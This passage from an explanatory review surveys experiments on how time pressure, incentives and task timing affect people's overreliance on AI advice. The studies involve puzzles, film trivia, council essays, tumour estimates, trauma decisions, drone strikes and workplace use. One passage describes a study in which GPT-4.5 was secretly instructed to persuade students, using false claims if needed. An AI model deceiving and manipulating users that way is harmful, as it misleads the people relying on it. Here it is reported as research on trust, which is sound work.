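A chatbot that was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time would thus have done these people no harm on average. If they had copied every answer, they would have needed a chatbot at least as accurate as they were alone, about 46%, to avoid doing worse. Their break-even point was lower because they rejected a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

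The calculation assumes that the chatbot's mistakes are spread randomly across puzzles. If it failed mainly on puzzles that people usually solve without help, it would have to be right more often to break even. The calculation also assumes that people would keep consulting the chatbot and following its answers at the same rates however often it was wrong, and that its mistakes would still be the tempting ones. People might spot less tempting mistakes more often, but each one they accepted would be more likely to replace a right answer. The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but in real life a mistake that someone believes with 77% confidence may do more damage than one they doubt.

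### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In the second experiment, 228 people had thirty seconds to answer each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which was included to measure how well people did alone. On that puzzle, 46.9% of those without a time limit answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of those with one.

The deadline did not make people consult the chatbot or follow its replies more often, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to.

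| | No limit | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a right answer after asking | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer after asking | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Multiplying these rates gives a rough estimate of how often people took the chatbot's answer. When the chatbot was right, they took its answer on about 43% of all puzzles without the time limit and 34% with the limit. When it was wrong, the figures were 40% and 36%. So the deadline mainly reduced how often people took right answers, although the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

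That fits better with the idea that hurried people decide on less evidence, and so make more mistakes of both kinds, than with the idea that they simply accept whatever they read. Another explanation is that some people may have asked the chatbot and then run out of time before they could answer. If a tenth of those who asked ran out of time and were counted as not following, then 72.3% of all consultations would be about 80% of the finished ones. The deadline would then have made people slightly more willing to follow a wrong answer.

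Shaw and Nave also pooled all three experiments, and there they do report that time pressure increased surrender. They sorted the cases in which someone had asked and received a wrong answer into three outcomes. The person could follow the chatbot, reject it and answer correctly, or reject it and still be wrong. The approximate shares, worked out from the changes they report, are:

| Outcome after a wrong answer from the chatbot | Baseline | Time pressure |
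|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and was right | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and was still wrong | 6% | 14% |

The statistical test compares following the chatbot with rejecting its answer and finding the right one. On this measure, the odds of surrender were about three times as high under time pressure, although the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no increase to a nearly tenfold one. Most of the change came from a drop in correct rejections. People rejected the chatbot's answer only slightly less often under time pressure, but when they did, they usually failed to find the right answer in time. The deadline seems to have reduced their ability to solve the puzzle much more than their willingness to doubt the chatbot.

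Shaw and Nave's labels add to the confusion because a correct rejection counts as cognitive offloading, even though the person may have ignored the chatbot and solved the whole puzzle alone.

### Did the chatbot soften the deadline?

Shaw and Nave write that an accurate AI "buffered" the harm from time pressure. In one sense it clearly did. They classed people who opened the chat at least twice as "AI-Users". When the chatbot was right, AI-Users under the deadline were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with no time limit.

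But a buffer should also reduce the accuracy people lose under a deadline, and the evidence for that is weak. In the pooled data, the deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no chatbot and when the chatbot was right, and by 11.3 points when it was wrong. An accurate chatbot therefore raised people's scores by about the same amount with or without the deadline.

The case for a buffer depends on comparing frequent and infrequent users. When the chatbot was right, the deadline lowered scores by 8.7 points among AI-Users and by 17.5 points among people who asked at most once. However, people chose how often to ask, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap. AI-Users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking a little less. The deadline could also have changed who counted as an AI-User, because someone who would have asked twice without it might have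 had time to ask only once.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. But they answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot might have led them to report more trust. Across the three experiments, people with a higher need for cognition or higher scores on a short intelligence test were somewhat better at resisting wrong answers. The second experiment provided no sign that a deadline changed the effects of trust, need for cognition or intelligence on reliance.

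### Money and feedback

The third experiment tested 450 people online, with no deadline. In one group, each correct answer earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and people learned immediately whether they had been right. The control group received neither these rewards nor the feedback.

People given money and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed 92.2% of the right answers, compared with 87.6%. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more distrustful of every answer.

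Money and feedback improved unaided thinking even more, which changes how much the chatbot helped. The next table shows average accuracy in each condition, with the chatbot right about half of the time.

| Condition | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 51.3% | +5.5 |
| Second experiment, no limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5.0 |
| Second experiment, thirty seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6.3 |
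| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7.2 |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −0.9 |

In the second and third experiments, the unaided figures come from one puzzle per person, so the differences could easily be off by several points. Still, money and feedback seem to have eliminated the chatbot's average benefit. By the same calculation as before, the control group needed a chatbot that was right about 31% of the time to break even, while the motivated group needed one that was right about 53% of the time. The motivated group solved more puzzles alone, so they had less to gain from a right answer and more to lose from a wrong one. Trying harder protected them from many bad answers, but when the chatbot was wrong they still scored only 45.5%, nearly 19 points below what they managed without it.

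Shaw and Nave hoped that this experiment would also help distinguish surrender from a simple shortcut based on how accurate the AI seems. They reasoned that people who follow a chatbot because they think it is accurate should follow it less after learning of its mistakes. People did follow it much less, which seems to support the shortcut explanation. Shaw and Nave emphasise that people still followed most of the wrong answers. But people had only seven puzzles in which to learn how often the chatbot was wrong, and it was right half of the time, so they could still have believed it was accurate.

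The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. Students answered 30 two-option questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half of the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

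When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of those with the reliable assistant adopted its view in the fifth conversation, as did 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong in all four earlier ones. Jones and colleagues report lower figures for the four experiments combined, probably because the later experiments ended with questions on which people felt sure of their answers. With feedback, a reliable assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so people seem to have learned almost nothing about an assistant's reliability from talking to it.

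These conversations were harder to resist than an ordinary chatbot's reply because everyone had to talk to the assistant, and it had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, with false claims if necessary. The result about feedback probably applies more widely, though, because someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often never finds out whether the answer was right.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

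Shaw and Nave scored each answer as right or wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people would have preferred not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on the choice not to answer, with 3,132 people and no time limit. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could answer, write "I don't know" or leave the box blank.

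The researchers chose the questions so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. In the first experiment, people could put each question to the live model. It failed to respond about a tenth of the time, so the later experiments used wrong answers saved from the first. Without AI, people declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%.

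The other three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

| Access to the AI's answer | Money | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
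| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Displayed | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Displayed | Yes, with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the first pair of rows, among people with no money at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers from 55% to 89%. About half of that increase came from questions that people would otherwise have answered correctly, and the rest from questions that they would have declined to answer. Their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

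People were more careful when money was at stake, asking for the AI's answer on fewer questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 out of six in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another) and getting more answers right. But they still rarely declined. Under the payment rule, people in the first of these experiments would have lost about 7 cents on average without the AI and 38 cents with it. The researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from a search engine.

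Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether it makes sense to rely on an adviser depends on what a person could reasonably expect beforehand. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong, and people with the AI put their confidence at about 74. Answering was a reasonable choice given what they believed about the AI, though that belief was badly mistaken.

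The same figures give reason to doubt that AI lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to answer. For example, a person who declines to answer whenever their confidence is below 40 will answer if AI raises their confidence from 30 to 76, even though their threshold hasn't changed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare the confidence level below which people decline to answer with and without AI.

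The AI's answers had nearly the same effect whether people were shown them or asked for them, although no experiment assigned people at random to one or the other. This similarity may be specific to the task. When no money was at stake, people asked for the AI's answer on about 90% of the questions, so they usually saw it either way. Shaw and Nave's participants asked on only about half of their puzzles, perhaps because a person can solve a puzzle by thinking but can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. A deadline would probably matter less for questions like the one about the turtle, since extra time doesn't help someone who has nothing to reason from.

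The AI was not always wrong, because one of its three saved answers about the turtle was "green", which the researchers' marking scheme accepts. Someone who copied every saved answer in full would therefore have scored about 6% on average, close to the 7% that people scored when the answers appeared automatically and no money was at stake.

The experiments show what people do with an AI that is nearly always wrong, but newer models did much better on the same questions. In sample replies that the researchers collected in July 2026, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to five of the six. People working alone averaged fewer than two correct answers, so a person who copied GPT-5.5's replies would have done better by never saying "I don't know".

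## Experiments on longer tasks: early or late access to the AI

Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, used puzzles and film questions that each have one right answer, so a person can either accept or reject the chatbot's answer. A reasoned essay has no single right answer. Suppose a resident asks an AI whether the town should sell a park, and reads that a sale would raise money and make room for housing. Both points may be true, but if the park also soaks up floodwater, the resident can reach a bad conclusion without believing anything false, because they never looked for a third point.

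Counting how many of the AI's mistakes people accept would miss this kind of harm, so researchers look at which arguments people use and what they remember. A longer task also lets people choose when to use the AI. Using it from the start saves reading time, but its first reply may anchor the rest of their work. They can avoid this by working alone first, but they may then have too little time left to use the AI's help.

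### A council decision in 10 or 30 minutes

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied when participants could use the AI and how much time they had. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the local water. The company would deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to explain their decision in an essay based on seven documents, including a leaked estimate of cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant birthday interview with the company's founder.

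People had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a limit they had taken 20 minutes on average, so 10 minutes was a real constraint. Some could use a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o with the seven documents loaded, for the first third of the time. Others had it throughout, for the last third, or not at all. The late group with 10 minutes had it for three minutes and twenty seconds.

Essays earned a point for each argument on a list of valid arguments, each reference to a document, and each comment on a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error, or repeated argument.

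| Access to the chatbot | Score, 10 minutes | Score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | +0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | +1.22 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | +3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | +3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who started with the chatbot wrote the better essays. With 30 minutes, they wrote the worse ones.

The evidence is strongest for the last column. The test for an interaction, meaning that extra time helped some groups more than others, gives a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Comparisons between particular groups are much less certain. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access reliably beat those with late access, but neither group reliably beat people with no AI. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed reliably.

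The difference is clearer when groups are combined. With 30 minutes, the two groups that began with the chatbot averaged 4.61 and the two that began alone averaged 5.77. Based on the published margins of error, that gap is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is decent evidence that starting with the AI hurt performance when people had plenty of time. But choosing which groups to combine after seeing the results is likely to make the gap look firmer than it is.

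It is also unclear how much time people need before starting without AI leads to higher scores. If scores rose in a straight line between 10 and 30 minutes, people with no AI would overtake those with early access at about 19 minutes, and people with late access would overtake them at about 22. Both times are close to the 20 minutes people took when they were free to choose, so the order might make little difference to scores at a natural pace. But two time limits aren't enough to show whether scores rise in a straight line. If each extra minute helps less than the one before, the crossovers would come sooner.

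### How far to trust the scores

A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers graded 100 of them by hand as a check. The two agreed on 94.7% of decisions about whether an essay contained a given argument. Most of the listed arguments are missing from any one essay, so two graders would often agree by chance, but a measure that allows for this (Cohen's kappa) was still fairly good, at 0.76. The model might have detected arguments more easily when they were in a chatbot's wording. At both time limits, that would have favoured people who started with the AI, so it probably didn't cause the reversal.

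The group with early access and 10 minutes had 39 people, while the others had 48 to 52, so its score of 3.80 is the least certain in the table. The claim that early access helps people who are short on time depends heavily on that score.

The scoring system also rewards quantity. A council member with three decisive arguments might serve the city better than one with six weak ones, but would score lower. The researchers found no case of the chatbot misreporting a document in their own tests and pilots, so the experiment can show whether an accurate assistant narrows people's thinking, but not whether starting alone protects them from an assistant's mistakes.

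### Fewer arguments of their own

Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies to that person. People given 30 minutes made more of these arguments than people given 10, but the difference was tiny for those who had the chatbot from the start. It was 0.28 arguments with early access and 0.07 with continuous access, compared with 1.80 with late access and 2.10 with no access.

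This comparison exaggerates the difference. Every argument made by people without a chatbot counted as their own, because there were no chatbot replies for it to overlap with. People with continuous access saw more of the valid arguments when they had more time to ask (6.73 on average, up from 3.52), and an argument didn't count as their own once the chatbot had mentioned it, even if they would have thought of it anyway.

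The total number of arguments avoids this problem and shows a similar but milder pattern. Twenty more minutes added 0.84 arguments with early access, 1.16 with continuous access, 2.67 with late access and 2.09 with none. People with continuous access and 30 minutes used fewer arguments in their essays (4.42) than the chatbot had given them, so they weren't held back by a lack of material.

People who had the AI from the start may have stopped looking through the documents themselves. Those with 30 minutes and continuous access opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people with no AI. Few people in any group pasted the chatbot's text into their essays. Those who started with the chatbot mostly said they had used it to summarise documents or to check and clarify points, which many people would consider responsible use.

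Losing the chatbot partway through might also have discouraged the early group. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI that gave answers on request. When the researchers removed it without warning, those who had been using it did worse on the remaining problems and gave up more readily than people who had never had it. But discouragement can't be the whole explanation, because Zhi and colleagues told people in advance when access would end, and those who kept the chatbot throughout gained little more from extra time than those who lost it.

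### Seeing the other side

One drawback of thinking alone for longer was one-sidedness, which Zhi and colleagues measured as the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it. Among people given 30 minutes, those with no AI were the most one-sided.

This measure tends to rise with the number of arguments, because an essay with two arguments can't have a difference of four. If every argument favours one side or the other, a simple calculation gets around this:

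arguments on the weaker side = (total arguments − difference between the sides) / 2

The table applies it to the groups with 30 minutes, and adds how many of the seven documents' main ideas people could recall afterwards.

| Access to the chatbot | Total arguments | Difference between sides | Arguments on the weaker side | Main ideas recalled (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.56 | 3.79 | 0.4 | 2.23 |
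| Throughout | 4.42 | 3.34 | 0.5 | 2.03 |
| Late | 5.25 | 3.42 | 0.9 | 2.56 |
| None | 5.12 | 4.41 | 0.4 | 2.99 |

People with late access listed about one argument for the other side on average, compared with about half an argument or less for everyone else. Those who had the chatbot throughout were less one-sided mostly because they listed fewer arguments overall.

To see how late access helped, the researchers compared each essay just before the chatbot appeared with the final version. Of the 48 people in this group, 15 made their essays less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the offer and then added, on average, about two points in its favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. One had asked whether the city should accept the money, received a list of pros and cons, and worked some of the pros into a finished essay.

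Late access was much less useful to people with 10 minutes. They added only 0.68 arguments on average after the chatbot became available, and 38% reported using it little or not at all.

### What people remember

With 10 minutes, every group recalled about two of the seven main ideas. With 30 minutes, people without AI recalled almost three, reliably more than those with continuous access. Their advantage over people with early access was only marginal. Zhi and colleagues don't report a reliable interaction for recall, so the evidence that starting with AI wastes the extra time is weaker for recall than for essays.

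Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI access helped people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this could be due to chance. Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, but nobody broke them on the test a week later.

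Zhi and colleagues asked what particular documents said, and a person who reads summaries has less reason to open the documents. Contractor and Reyes instead tested knowledge of a subject, which a chatbot can explain. Their students also knew that a test was coming and could win money for correct answers, and the AI group reported spending a smaller share of its time on writing and more on reading and searching. Students who used the AI to explain things kept their advantage a week later, while those who had it write for them did not. But students chose how to use it, and only 9% of the AI users, a handful of people, relied on it purely to do the work.

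### Trying first in other kinds of work

Zhi and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only one that varies both the deadline and whether people get the AI early or late in a long task. Other researchers have varied the timing of access without a tight deadline, and they mostly find some benefit from trying the task before using the AI.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. People who tried first produced 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for those who had GPT-4 from the start, but this difference was marginal. Their ideas clearly overlapped less with GPT-4's, which is partly inevitable because nobody can borrow from suggestions they haven't seen yet.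 They also felt more creative and more in control. They took about 12 minutes instead of 10, which would matter under a deadline.

In mathematics, trying a problem first helped people learn a method they could later use without AI. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people practised school-level problems and then took a test without help. The first experiment, with 1,200 people, varied whether they attempted each practice problem before or after seeing the answer, and whether the answer came with an explanation from a language model. The explanations improved test scores most for people who had tried first, but they also helped people who read them before trying. In a second experiment, people who saw explanations with errors still did somewhat better than people who saw only the correct answer.

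The benefit of a delay can be hard to separate from the benefit of using less AI. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) gave 105 students three short texts with questions. Some always had AI, some never did, and for others an algorithm decided when to allow it, favouring moments after a student had struggled. On a later test without AI, students with timed access scored 5.11 out of 8 and those with constant access scored 4.03. But students with no AI scored 5.25, and 43% of those with timed access never used the AI, either because the algorithm didn't offer it or because they chose not to. Everyone in a session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so differences between sessions could explain some of the gap.

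*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) gave people AI help from the start but delayed its drafting for one group. Participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week, with a suggested but unenforced time of 20 minutes. In the delayed group, the AI would guide and question people but wouldn't draft anything until they had written down a position and a supporting claim. These people spent about five minutes longer on the essay than people with an ordinary chatbot. They then spent about five minutes less looking for flaws in AI-written passages based on the same sources, and were about as accurate. The total time was therefore the same, which suggests that extra time spent early can be recovered when a related task follows, though not when there is only one essay to write.

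Another group got the drafting feature after a similar delay, regardless of how much they had written. They spent almost three minutes longer on the passages than the people who had earned the feature by writing, so the benefit may not come from the delay alone. This comparison is weak because Su and colleagues recruited the delayed group separately, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays before receiving the feature.

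People who had to state a position first also included fewer counterclaims than people with the ordinary chatbot. Zhi and colleagues' late group became more balanced after consulting the AI, but many of its members used the chatbot to test a finished argument or list pros and cons. In Su and colleagues' experiment, fewer than half of the people who unlocked the drafting feature used it. Writing down a view first may make people less likely to consider the other side unless they then ask for the case against it.

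## Evidence from professionals and everyday users

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online recruits doing unfamiliar tasks. People who do a job every day might spot a wrong answer in seconds, or have habits that a deadline hardly changes. A few researchers have tested professionals under time limits. Others have interviewed people about their use of AI or recorded what they did with it. These methods give researchers less control over the conditions but a closer view of real habits.

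### Ten seconds to count tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist usually judges by eye what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells. If the true share is lower than the pathologist thinks, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Pathologists make these estimates quickly even on an ordinary day, and their estimates often differ.

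Rosbach and colleagues gave this task to 28 experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts had ten seconds for each timed image. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made larger errors on the rest.

To measure reliance, the researchers used a relative of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

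Reliance is 0 if the expert repeats the first estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce but that is small in practice. If an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, reliance of 0.48 gives a final answer of 29.6%, and reliance of 0.54 gives 30.8%.

Unlike the weight of advice, this formula ignores whether people move toward the AI's answer or away from it. Suppose an expert says 30%, the AI says 50%, and two weeks later the expert says 20%. The weight of advice would be −0.5, but this formula gives 0.25. An expert who ignored the AI and judged the image differently the second time would seem to rely on it. Less consistent judgements under the countdown could therefore have raised the score on their own. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the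 score was due to inconsistency.

If the experts did lean more on the AI when rushed, they may have been right to. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The AI reduced their average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 with it, although the difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance.

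The claim that hurry makes automation bias more severe first appeared in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). That paper describes the same experiment with the same 28 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The researchers counted cases in which an expert working alone gave an estimate on the correct side of the 25% line, then gave one on the wrong side, as the AI had. There were 19 such cases in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it, but their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

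This gap is weak evidence that hurry made the errors larger. With 19 varied cases on each side, it is only about 1.35 times its standard error, even before allowing for cases that may come from the same person or image, so it could well be due to chance. The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest change in how often such errors occur.

The experts also switched from the wrong side of the 25% line to the correct side, where the AI's estimate was, but only 29 times, compared with 38 harmful switches. So the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average without clearly improving the decision they are meant to inform.

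The experts rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Those who had been more confident without the AI relied on it slightly less, by about 0.03 for each point of confidence, while those who were more confident with the AI relied on it more, by about 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people may align with the AI because it reassures them. But people rated their confidence after making each estimate, so they may also have felt reassured because their estimate was close to the AI's.

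In the model, experts with over 15 years in the field relied on the AI about 0.18 less than people with less than five years, three times the difference that the countdown made. However, the least experienced group had only two people, and relying less on an AI is no advantage when the AI is right.

In a real laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting. A pathologist can spend five seconds on an easy sample and a minute on a hard one. The study's countdown prevented this, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

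### Emergency doctors who have already decided

In an emergency, information arrives piece by piece, and a doctor may reach a decision before an AI has enough information to recommend anything. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated this in 12 cases based on injured children treated at a hospital in Washington, D.C. A voice described each patient for about 90 seconds. Participants had until 30 seconds after the description ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or certain other treatments.

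The participants handled three cases without AI. In three more, a display summarized the findings as the voice gave them, and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six, it also gave a recommendation at the end. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendation as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7), and 1.26 times as high with the summary alone (0.8 to 2.0).

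The difference between the two displays could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that an explicit recommendation helps and a summary doesn't. The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. The two displays worked identically until the voice stopped, but the final answers people chose before then were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was still to come and 55% of the time when it wasn't. Some of this gap arises because the early group excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer. But people made only 16 such corrections in 408 decisions, so chance or differences between the cases probably explain part of the recommendation's apparent benefit.

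The doctors rarely gave up a right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, switching in only two of 31 such decisions. They also usually kept a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared, doing so in 51 of 66 decisions. In about a third of all decisions, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

This resembles what Cao and colleagues found with ordinary participants, who tended to keep their first answers when they had little time to weigh the AI's suggestion. The overreliance rate also depends heavily on how overreliance is defined. If it includes every wrong decision made after a wrong recommendation, the rate is 48%, or 34 of the 71 wrong recommendations that people stayed to see. In 26 of those 34 decisions, however, the person had already made the mistake alone.

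Showing the recommendation earlier would give it more influence, but the AI would have less information to base it on. Mastrianni and colleagues see this as a basic difficulty for AI in emergencies, because the patient's condition is still unfolding while the team decides.

When asked afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. A surgical trainee said that in a real emergency, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Several others worried about the legal consequences of overruling it. A simulation lacks such consequences, and their effect is hard to predict. Treating a real patient might make a doctor more careful about accepting advice, or make following it feel safer than overruling it.

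### Four seconds to decide on an attack

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested a much shorter deadline with 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators. Each scene involved a mix of enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure, and participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some blocks of trials, an AI recommendation appeared after they had looked at the scene.

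Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenes where an attack was clearly justified and 1.8% of those where it was clearly wrong. They attacked in 60.3% of the morally difficult scenes, where attacking could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops. Salatino and colleagues expected the shorter time limit to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but they report no effect of the limit or the AI on how often people attacked.

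The clear scenes left almost no room for an effect. In the difficult ones, participants could have relied heavily on the AI without changing how often they attacked. If the AI recommended attacking in 60% of those scenes, participants could have followed it every time and still attacked at the usual rate. Salatino and colleagues don't report how often the recommendations were right or how often participants followed them, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the deadline increased overreliance.

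People felt less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it, and 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with 4 seconds. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of the deadline as support for the idea that hurry leads to overreliance. But people could reasonably feel less responsible for a four-second decision even if they had ignored the AI.

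Salatino and colleagues describe a more informative experiment, published by Tatasciore and Loft in 2024. Participants used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions, and they caught fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Salatino and colleagues also cite Rieger and Manzey's 2022 experiment on luggage screening, which is harder to interpret. They mention it because people agreed with many incorrect recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of time pressure reducing reliance. Both descriptions can be true, because people can follow a system less often overall and still accept many of its mistakes.

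### Ambulance crews who leave the AI until later

Ambulance crews work under time pressure, and they seem to do so mostly without AI. For *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical technicians and paramedics across the United States in June and July 2025. Nineteen mentioned using AI for learning and similar purposes, such as writing practice scenarios. Six used it for tasks related to their emergency work, such as writing reports or reading up on a condition. They rarely used it during a call.

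Part of the reason is that asking takes time. Four of the 25 said that using an AI on a call could take too long, especially if they had to check its answer against another source. Fifteen thought it could add to their mental load or interrupt their work. These crews may be an extreme example of how a deadline can discourage people from asking, and for them overreliance during a call is still mostly a future concern.

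They rely instead on practised routine. Nine said that under stress people fall back on their training rather than rise to the occasion. A medical protocol is also a shortcut, since it lets a paramedic act without weighing everything about the patient. But unlike with a chatbot's reply, somebody has already thought it through slowly, when nobody's life depended on their speed.

The crews also described a problem that checking an AI's reasoning wouldn't solve. Nineteen said that information gets distorted as it passes from the caller through the dispatcher to them. One had several times answered a call about abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest. An AI could reason correctly from the dispatcher's message and still give dangerous advice, and a crew would have to look at the patient to find the mistake.

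Nine of the 25 feared that crews, particularly less experienced ones, would rely too much on AI and lose skills. Interviews like these record what people fear and what they think they would do. A paramedic who says they would distrust an AI might still follow one that answered instantly and was usually right. The tools have also improved since the summer of 2025.

### Office workers and the checks they skip

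Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. The workers described when they had thought critically about a task, for example by setting a clear goal, refining the request or checking the reply against other sources or their own knowledge.

The users gave lack of time as one reason for not thinking critically. They also said that it hadn't occurred to them, that they didn't see it as part of their job, and that they knew too little about a subject to improve the AI's reply. More time would help those who were rushed, but it would do little for someone who hadn't thought of checking or wouldn't recognise a mistake.

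Workers who were more confident in the AI for a particular task reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. Similarly, pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study who trusted their own estimates relied slightly less on the AI. Both results fit the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. The survey can't show whether the workers' confidence was misplaced. They relied on AI most readily for routine, low-stakes tasks, where their trust may well have been justified.

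Lee and colleagues also found that people using AI spent less effort gathering information and producing a draft, and more on verifying the result and fitting it to their needs. This could make deadlines more harmful than they used to be. If a worker runs late on a report they are writing themselves, it is visibly unfinished, but with an AI's help they may have a complete report that nobody has checked.

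Self-reports can be misleading. People who never noticed that an answer needed checking can't say why they didn't check it. Being too busy is also easier to admit than not caring. Lee and colleagues gave participants examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which made the questions clearer but may have prompted people to remember, or claim, more of it.

The finished work wouldn't reliably show whether a person had read an AI's text critically. As Lee and colleagues point out, someone who uses the text unchanged may have read it critically and decided that it needed no changes.

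### People who prefer someone else to decide

Some people may accept an AI's answer quickly even when they have plenty of time. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Passing the Buck to AI*, an online experiment in which 810 volunteers judged whether statements about food were facts or myths. They could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and explanation for a statement, which the researchers had prepared in advance.

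A questionnaire measured how people usually make decisions. Vigilant people gather and weigh information before deciding. Hypervigilant people decide hurriedly and anxiously. Buckpassers prefer to leave decisions to others and agree with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

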